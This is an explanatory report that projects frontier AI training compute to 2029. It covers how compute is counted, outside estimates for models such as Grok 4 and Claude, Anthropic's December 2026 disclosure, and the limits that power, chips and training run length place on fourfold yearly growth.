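# Projecting frontier AI training compute to 2029: can fourfold yearly growth continue on existing power and chip plans?

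## Training compute and the question of fourfold growth

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce one AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster.) GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2×10^21 FLOP to train. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as many. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on the subject, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

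Most of this growth has come from buying more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), training compute has risen about 4x a year since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys has risen only 1.35x a year. This implies that spending has grown about 3x a year. Sustaining this growth requires ever more factories, power stations and money. Companies announce these years ahead, so a projection can be checked against their plans.

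### Two ways to count a training run

One method starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 ≈ 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

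The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, would need 6×10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is 20 times too high.

The other method starts from the hardware:

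training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips could have done 1.0×10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization they did 4.0×10^25, which is within about ten percent of the figure from the parameter count.

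Meta published the details that make such a cross-check possible, but OpenAI did not do so for GPT-4. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4's hardware at about 24,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 0.3×10^15 FLOP/s. If the run lasted 100 days, as outsiders have guessed, and averaged 35 percent of peak speed, it used 2.2×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI labels its own GPT-4 estimate "speculative", which allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction. The upper end of that range seems too high, at least if the hardware reports are right, because those chips could not have exceeded 6×10^25 FLOP even at full speed for 100 days.

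Convention partly determines which computing belongs in the total. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines to the EU's AI Act, accepts both methods, asks for accuracy within 30 percent, and wants companies to include nearly everything that makes a potentially high-risk model more capable. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts, but computing used for failed experiments and safety tests does not. Epoch's database instead records fine-tuning (further training of a finished base model) in a separate column. Two careful people can therefore give different totals for the same model, and the gap widens as developers do more training after the first stage.

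### Number formats, H100-equivalents and power

Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in eight, which is coarser but faster. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 2×10^15 in 8-bit formats. Epoch and the European Commission both count every operation the same, whatever its precision. So a developer who moves from BF16 to FP8 can report twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same time, if utilization doesn't fall. Any comparison across years has to allow for this one-off doubling.

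The same factor of two can arise when different kinds of chip are added up in "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI now defines this unit by peak 8-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's older work compared chips by their 16-bit speed. A planned Amazon cluster of up to 100,000 Trainium2 chips came to 66,000 H100-equivalents on the 16-bit measure and 33,000 on the 8-bit one.

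Data center power figures can refer to IT power or whole-site power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the processors, switches and other equipment around it bring the IT power per chip to nearly 1,400 watts. Cooling and distribution losses add about a fifth, for a whole-site figure that Epoch AI rounds to 1,700 watts per chip. One gigawatt of IT power therefore runs about 730,000 H100s, while one gigawatt of whole-site power runs only about 590,000. The 96 large AI data centers in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of whole-site capacity, a difference of 30 percent. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

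### Growth rates and powers of ten

Some authors give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. For a yearly factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. A quantity that grows 4x a year doubles every six months, while 5x growth means doubling every 5.2 months and 3x growth every 7.6 months. Conversely, a doubling time of T months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/T). Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, writing on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in October 2026, found that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5x a year.

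Small differences in the yearly growth factor compound quickly. Over three years, growth of 3x a year multiplies the starting figure by 27, 4x by 64, and 5x by 125.

Forecasts and laws tend to use powers of ten, and at 4x a year each tenfold increase takes about 20 months. GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP, so 10^26 is five times as much, 10^27 is 50 times and 10^28 is 500 times. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26. A 100-day run in BF16 at 40 percent utilization would need 29,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP and 290,000 to reach 10^27. Reaching 10^28 would take 2.9 million, drawing about 5 GW. Newer chips and FP8 lower these numbers, but the totals help explain why electricity is part of the discussion.

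### Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study

The question in its current form dates from August 2024, when Sevilla and colleagues asked in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* whether growth of about 4x a year could last to the end of the decade. They first extrapolated from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at 4.1x a year would bring training compute to about 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030. A model trained with that much compute would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2.

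The rest of the study tested this number against four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency (the unavoidable delays within a training run). For power and chips, Epoch estimated the supply in 2030, took the share that one developer could put into one run, and converted it into FLOP, assuming that runs last two to nine months. For data and latency, it estimated the largest model that the available text, images and time would allow. It gave the uncertain inputs low, middle and high values and treated some of them as correlated. For instance, slower progress in chip design goes with longer runs, because developers then gain less by waiting for better hardware. The ranges below are Epoch's 80 percent intervals as of 2024.

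| Constraint | Central ceiling for one run in 2030 (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10^29 | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 9×10^29 | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | about 3×10^30 (midpoint of range) | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | about 2×10^31 (midpoint of range) | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

The midpoints for data and latency are calculated on a logarithmic scale. The figure for power is also the study's overall estimate, because Epoch AI expected power to limit training compute first.

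The cluster behind Llama 3.1 405B had an installed power demand of 27 MW. A run on trend for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, FP8 by a factor of two and longer runs by a factor of three. These savings multiply to 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times the cluster's power, or about 6 GW. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15 percent a year. Other uses would take 60 GW of that. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and give 80 percent of its share to one run, or 8 GW.

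So supply exceeded demand, though not by much, and the 8 GW would be spread over several sites. Epoch thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW. Even with 5 GW, a campus would need about 300 days to reach 2×10^29 FLOP.

An on-trend training run would use about 16 million H100-equivalent chips for six months in FP8. Epoch projected that chip production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. The bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, and production of that memory. In the median projection, a single developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

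**Data.** The study relied on the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding that a model makes the best use of its compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. By the formula above, compute then equals 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so a run with 100 times the compute needs only ten times the data. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for 8×10^28 FLOP, which falls short of the trend. Epoch's estimate closed the gap by adding images and video, but the number of text tokens a picture is worth is very uncertain (the study allowed for 2 to 290). This uncertainty is a large part of why the range spans more than three orders of magnitude. The estimate left out synthetic data, which is text generated by models.

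Latency limits how large a training run can get in a fixed time, because each batch of data has to pass through every layer of the model before the next can start. Larger models have more layers and need more batches. Bigger batches help, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each one adds little. Epoch placed the resulting limit far beyond the trend, but utilization may start to fall earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that for a three-month run with most current technology, this happens at about 10^28 FLOP, a size they expected the trend to reach in about three years. Better connections between chips could move that point to about 10^30. A projection to 2029 that holds utilization constant assumes that developers will have solved this problem.

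Taking the four limits together, Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2×10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. People often cite this, fairly, as a finding that the trend can continue, but the central estimate for power is only just enough to sustain it. The largest runs in mid-2024 used around 5×10^25 FLOP. Reaching the bottom of the estimated power range by 2030 would take growth of 2.7x a year, and reaching the top would take nearly 6x. Epoch AI considered both plausible, though the resulting runs would differ a hundredfold in compute.

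The study also covered only what is possible, not whether anyone would pay for it. Epoch estimated that the chips for a three-month run would cost around $200 billion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which used the study in its own planning, notes that technical feasibility is not evidence that developers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, from September 2025, slightly lowers Epoch's earlier estimate. It expects training runs of about 10^29 FLOP on clusters costing more than $100 billion, if trends hold. The full report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, lists a turn in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the things that could break those trends. *Slowdown After 2028* instead expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and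 natural text to run out at around the same time. Repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

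## How much compute the largest models have used so far

AI companies usually keep the amount of compute used in their largest training runs secret for competitive reasons, so nearly every available figure is an outsider's estimate. Estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of four or more. In December 2026, Anthropic said that public estimates for its models had typically been too high.

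### How outsiders estimate an undisclosed run

Chip counts are the best evidence of how much compute a model used. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pretrained Grok 3 on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Running that cluster for three months at 40 percent utilization would give about 3×10^26 FLOP in BF16. Epoch AI estimates 4.6×10^26 FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. A longer run or better utilization would account for the difference.

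Outsiders can often count the chips in a large cluster, because it shows up in satellite images, building permits and company announcements. The length of the training run is harder to find out. As Epoch AI notes, some developers say only that training took "months", and a six-month run uses three times as much compute as a two-month one. Utilization could be anywhere between 30 and 50 percent, which adds a factor of 1.7 to the uncertainty, and not knowing whether the developer used BF16 or FP8 adds a factor of two. Together, these unknowns leave a tenfold range in estimated compute even when the number of chips is certain.

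Training compute can be estimated from cost instead of chip count. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, one dollar buys about 7×10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, and the quoted cost is too vague to support a much narrower one.

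If a developer has published nothing useful about hardware or cost, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese developer known for efficient training, was 4.6×10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

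That miss probably came at least partly from a bias in the method. If a developer gets more out of each FLOP than its rivals, its models score higher for the same compute, and the method overestimates how much compute they used. Epoch reduces the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but this can't correct for a developer that has since become even more efficient. Epoch also doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering.

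A finished model's price and output speed also give clues to its size. Processing one token of input takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so one can estimate the number of active parameters from the price per token, using guesses about the seller's profit margin and how busy the chips are. Speed gives a rough limit on total size, because the chips must read the model's parameters from memory on each pass that produces text. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips takes about 36 milliseconds to read all of its memory. A model that fills half of that memory therefore allows at most about 55 passes a second, though developers can get several tokens out of one pass.

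This approach becomes less reliable at the step from parameters to training compute, because it requires assuming how many training tokens the developer used per active parameter. If that ratio is r and the model has N active parameters, the usual formula gives training compute as 6 × r × N². A twofold error in the parameter count therefore causes a fourfold error in the compute estimate, on top of any error in r.

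Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by how uncertain they are. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of three, "Likely" within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is "Speculative".

### The largest known runs

Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and its training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, became the largest on record. The table below gives Epoch's estimates for these two and some other large models known by mid-2025.

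| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | Grok 3's resources, scaled up |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Chips, training time, company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Comparison with smaller Claude models |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Still in training | 5.2×10^25 | Parameters and training tokens |
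| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware |

Grok 4 has the highest estimated training compute, at 5×10^26 FLOP, but that figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It based all three numbers on what is known about Grok 3 and on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". At full BF16 speed, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.9×10^26 FLOP, so the estimated total implies 56 percent utilization. That is above the usual range for large runs, and reinforcement learning, which made up much more of Grok 4's training than of Grok 3's, tends to have lower utilization than pretraining. At 40 percent utilization, the same hours would yield 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Using FP8 for some of the training could explain the difference, but xAI has not published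 enough to confirm this.

GPT-4.5's training compute is even less certain. Epoch's benchmark-based estimate is 6.4×10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the compute used for Grok 4. Yet in explaining its estimate for Claude Opus 4, Epoch groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model of possibly similar scale. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has put GPT-4.5 at around 6×10^26 FLOP (counted in FP8), almost ten times Epoch's number. For several important models of the period, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gave no number and judged only that they had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, so a list of the largest known runs partly reflects which companies disclose information about their training.

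Epoch AI updated its database of more than 3,700 models as recently as November 24. But as of September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in its summary of key findings, 14 months after the model came out. If the record had grown 4x a year since then, it would have reached about 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than that, or companies have done runs that large without disclosing them. There isn't enough public information to tell which.

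Grok 4 may also be an unusual model to start a projection from. The AI newsletter Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, notes that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* describes Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 405B as models whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. If so, the record overstates how much compute a typical frontier model needs. It is still the right number for projecting the largest training run, but projecting the compute behind the most capable models requires a different and probably lower one.

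### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, stated that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the same record for OpenAI's models in November.

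Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish added the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that some of the models were well below the 10^26 line, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers have since moved a good deal of work into later stages. If the figures had covered only pretraining, the total could therefore have been well above 10^26.

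The statement deserves more weight than any outside estimate, since Anthropic knows its own totals. It could be self-serving, because it makes the company look unusually efficient. But McCandlish made it while supporting a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic says would probably bring more Claude models under regulation.

It also helps explain why the public estimates ran high. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and people who infer compute from a model's abilities will mistake that progress for scale. In Kaplan's data, for example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss. Ranking those two by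 score alone would probably have put their pretraining in the wrong order.

Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, also makes compute totals ambiguous. If Anthropic trained a smaller Claude model partly on the outputs of a larger one, the smaller model's total would depend on whether it included a share of the larger model's compute. The European Commission's rules on synthetic data would count the compute used to generate those outputs, but a company calculating its own total could reasonably leave it out.

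The disclosure covers only one company. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their numbers. If it is right, a rival's model of equal ability took more compute. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Either larger runs or better methods could produce that. The two companies measure loss on different text, so comparing their curves can't show which used more compute.

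### Nesov's revised estimates

In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took Anthropic's claim to mean that its frontier models mostly need no more than 10^26 FLOP, and worried about the effect on treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replied that the claim was narrower, covering only "most of the Claude models" released in 2026. Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.0 possibly is. Opus 5.5 and the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's most capable lines, could all be above it.

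Nesov had earlier published detailed estimates for these models. For the largest models of 2026, Nesov started from electricity, guessing that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 GW of computing at the end of 2025 and used 300 MW of it for pretraining. That is enough to power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Running them for three months in FP8 at 40 percent utilization gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP, the figure Nesov assigned to Mythos 5.

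Nesov assumed that the Opus 4 models used a quarter of the hardware, about 50,000 H100s, and therefore a quarter of the compute, about 3×10^26 FLOP. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure, because it is three times the 10^26 FLOP threshold that some Opus models probably fell below. The table shows the old and new guesses.

| Assumption for the Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
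|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Hardware (H100s or equivalent) | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60 to 70% | about 40% |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3×10^26 | about 7.5×10^25 |

Nesov had expected developers to train in the FP8 number format because Nvidia designed its new Rubin chips around it. Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, a much bigger gain than older chips offer. The estimate halves if Anthropic stayed with BF16, and halves again if it used half as many chips.

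The remaining changes follow from the model's price. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.8, and outside analysts put its gross margin on that model at more than 80 percent. Nesov's earlier guess of 650 billion active parameters was consistent with those figures. But with 120 training tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute means half the parameters, or about 325 billion. A model that size would cost so little to run that Anthropic's margin would be too high to match the analysts' estimate, unless its chips spent most of their time idle or waiting for data. Nesov calculated that their utilization would have to be about 30 percent.

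Nesov found a combination of a larger model and lower utilization more plausible. With 60 tokens per parameter instead of 120, the same training compute fits a model of 450 billion active parameters, which costs more to serve, and utilization needs to fall only to about 40 percent. The figures are consistent, since training that model would take 6 × 60 × (4.5×10^11)², or 7.3×10^25 FLOP, and 25,000 H100s running for three months in BF16 at 40 percent utilization would supply 7.8×10^25. However, the estimate rests on one new fact and several adjustable assumptions, and a different combination would have fitted equally well.

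The disclosure doesn't directly contradict the estimate of 1.3×10^27 for the largest models. A company can release a few very large models in a year and still have most of its releases below 10^26, especially if several releases share one base. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably both share bases this way, continuing to pretrain an existing model and releasing versions of it along the way. The four Opus releases below 10^26 might then come from only one or two big pretraining runs.

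But the same assumptions produced both of Nesov's original figures, so an error in one is a reason to distrust the other. If Mythos and Fable took four times as much compute as the Opus 4 models, their revised total is 3×10^26 in BF16. Nesov uses this number for Fable 5.0 in an example but doesn't fully commit to it. The change of format accounts for a factor of two in the drop from 1.3×10^27. The rest of the drop means that Anthropic used fewer chips, or used them for less time, than Nesov had thought.

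Nesov has also lowered the forecast for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027. The new guess is 1.5×10^27 FLOP in BF16, down from 6×10^27 in FP8.

### What an error in the starting point costs

If the starting figure is too high by a factor of k and compute grows by a factor of g each year, every later milestone will arrive 12 × ln k / ln g months late. For a starting figure five times too high and growth of 4x a year, the delay is 13.9 months, so a model projected for January 2028 would arrive around March 2029.

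| Starting point too high by a factor of | Delay at 3x a year | Delay at 4x a year | Delay at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (for example, FP8 taken for BF16) | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 3 (limit of Epoch AI's "Confident" label) | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 10 (limit of "Likely") | 25 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 30 (limit of "Speculative") | 37 months | 29 months | 25 months |

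An error in the starting point shifts projected dates by the same amount however far ahead one looks, so over long periods it matters less than an error in the growth rate, which compounds. Over three years, though, the starting-point error can easily be the larger of the two. Mistaking 4x yearly growth for 5x roughly doubles the projected figure for 2029, while a starting point five times too high multiplies it by five.

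The projection also depends on the date of the starting figure. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP dates from July 2025, and growth of 4x a year from then would have brought the largest run to about 3.6×10^27 FLOP by December 2026. If one instead assumes that no run has exceeded Grok 4's, the largest at the end of 2026 is still 5×10^26 FLOP, one-seventh as much, and the projection reaches each higher level of compute 17 months later.

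The largest run completed by the end of 2026 probably took between 3×10^26 and 1.3×10^27 FLOP. The lower figure doesn't depend on Anthropic, because Grok 4's estimated compute is about that large even with fairly ordinary utilization. The upper figure is Nesov's earlier estimate, which the disclosure makes less likely but doesn't rule out. About 5×10^26 is a reasonable middle value. Nothing published so far excludes a larger, undisclosed run at OpenAI or Google.

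The choice of starting point also affects whether continued growth looks feasible. Epoch AI's 2024 study derives its power and chip limits from projected supply, so they are the same for every starting point. The study's central limit for electric power is 2×10^29 FLOP. At 4x a year, a start of 3×10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 leads to about 8×10^28 at the end of 2030, well under that limit. A start of 5×10^26 leads to 1.3×10^29, which is also under it. A start of 1.3×10^27 leads to 3.3×10^29, so the trend would reach the limit before the end of 2030.

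## Measuring the growth rate and extending it

With a starting point chosen, the projection needs a growth rate. Forecasters usually get one by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of past models' training compute:

log10(training compute) = a + b × release date in years

If the log-linear regression has slope b, compute grows by a factor of 10^b a year, so a slope of 0.7 means growth of about 5x a year. On the log scale, a model with twice the compute the line predicts and a model with half are equally far from the line. This suits compute estimates because their errors are usually multiplicative.

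Epoch AI gets its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new sample of the same size from its list of models, allowing repeats, refits the line, and does this up to 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 90 percent of the resulting slopes. It shows how much the answer depends on which models happen to be in the sample, but it doesn't account for an error that most of the estimates share.

### How the choice of models changes the rate

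Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) fitted growth trends to the same database in many ways. A model is "notable" if it set a benchmark record, drew many citations, made history or found wide use, and "frontier" if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
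| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Frontier, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

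The 9.5x growth rate mostly reflects language models catching up with the largest AI systems. They started out small and reached the size of those systems around 2020, after which their growth slowed to about 5x a year. Extending the 9.5x rate would mean assuming that the catch-up could happen again.

Frontier growth also slowed around 2018, and a line with a bend or a jump there did better than a single straight line in all of Epoch's resamples. One possible reason, which Epoch isn't confident in, is that early researchers could scale up quickly on existing hardware, while runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. The size of the bend depends heavily on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used an enormous amount of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games.

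The long-run growth rate stays between 5.2x and 5.4x a year whether we count the top five, ten or twenty models. It falls to 3.7x on the same data under Epoch's older definition, which picked models well above the average of a two-year window.

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x, based on models that were among the five largest at release. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports a closely related fit to 42 such models, which gives 4.8x a year, with an interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. The two estimates agree, but they are hardly independent evidence because they use much the same models.

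Comparing individual record-setting models suggests a rate nearer the bottom of that range. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there would have reached 4×10^25 by December 2023, and 5x would have reached 8×10^25. Gemini Ultra, released that month, took an estimated 5×10^25. Grok 4's estimated compute implies growth of 4.3x a year between May 2020 and July 2025. If nobody has trained a larger model since, the average from GPT-3 to December 2026 drops to 3.1x.

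To extend the trend, a forecaster should start from the largest recent run and apply the growth rate from the regression. The fitted line passes through the middle of the top five or ten models, so extending it would project the compute of a typical frontier model, not the largest one. Over three years, growth of 6x a year yields 3.4 times as much compute as growth of 4x. That range covers only uncertainty about the past rate, and whether the rate will last depends on what produced it.

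### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run (leaving utilization aside), so its growth factor is the product of three others. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each, using frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
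| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about a third |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about a quarter |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. Together, the three factors give growth of 3.6x a year, somewhat below the 4.2x Epoch measured for the same period, mainly because developers disclose different details for different models. Utilization may have added another 1.1x a year, but Epoch had utilization figures for only 22 models and left this factor out.

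Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have grown longer by 1.4x a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. It still attributes about a third of all scaling to longer runs, but that share fits the older estimate of 1.53x better. On a log scale, 1.4x is only about a fifth of the total growth of 4.8x a year.

Chips can keep getting faster and companies can keep buying more of them, but training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer has to finish a model before selling it.

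### Why very long runs waste money

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues worked out the limit with a simple model in *The longest training run* (2022). A developer wants a model by a deadline T and has a fixed budget, and has to choose a start date S. Starting later buys better hardware but leaves less time to use it. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total compute by the deadline is proportional to

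e^(g × S) × (T − S)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g. If only hardware improves, at the 2022 estimate of g = 0.281, the optimal run lasts 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten it, since a later run can use methods that didn't exist when the design of an earlier one was fixed. Sevilla and colleagues added 0.541 to g for algorithms, which cut the optimum to 1.2 years. Adding the growth of training budgets cut it to 6.5 months.

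Epoch's updated version assumes algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35x. The continuous rates are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.35 = 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. If one company starts a 15-month run now and a rival with the same budget waits 6.4 months and then trains for 8.6, both finish on the same day. The rival's hardware and methods are together about 2.1 times as good, so it ends up with about 20 percent more effective compute.

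Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the update because developers can, with some engineering, add new chips during a run. The estimated optimal run length is 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Large runs in 2024 lasted up to about 90 days, and if they lengthened by 1.4x a year, they would reach the optimum about three years later. In its full calculation, Epoch estimates that this would happen in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

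The limit on useful training run length depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is the least certain input. At 6x a year, the top of Epoch's range, the optimal length falls to 5.7 months. So if Anthropic is right that better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress, runs may already be close to that limit.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique on LessWrong, tested the model on 95 past runs and found that developers don't seem to plan this way. On average they used chips that were 2.5 years out of date. In almost every year, there was no sign that longer runs used worse hardware, which they should have if developers faced the trade-off. The model also doesn't account for a company reusing its chips after the run, which makes buying them late much cheaper than the formula implies.

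Yet the longest run in that sample lasted six months, within every proposed limit except the shortest, and the limits are plausible even by the critique's account. An Epoch researcher replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. That seems a better description of how companies behave, and it also gives them a reason to avoid very long runs. The case for a limit under a year is therefore stronger than the case for 8.6 months in particular.

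### The one-year analysis

Epoch AI also estimated how much compute past models would have used if their hardware had run for exactly a year, assuming that no run will last longer. This method doesn't require calculating an optimum. For the 19 models with a known training duration, Epoch AI divided training compute by run time to get the cluster's achieved speed, then multiplied that speed by the number of seconds in a year.

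If every training run had lasted a year, compute would have grown 3.2x a year, with an interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. Actual compute grew 4.8x a year because runs were also getting longer. It started far below the level of a one-year run but, if both trends continue, will reach that level around March 2029 (90 percent interval February 2028 to November 2030). After that, sustaining 4.8x growth would require runs longer than a year or faster hardware expansion. Otherwise, growth would fall to 3.2x.

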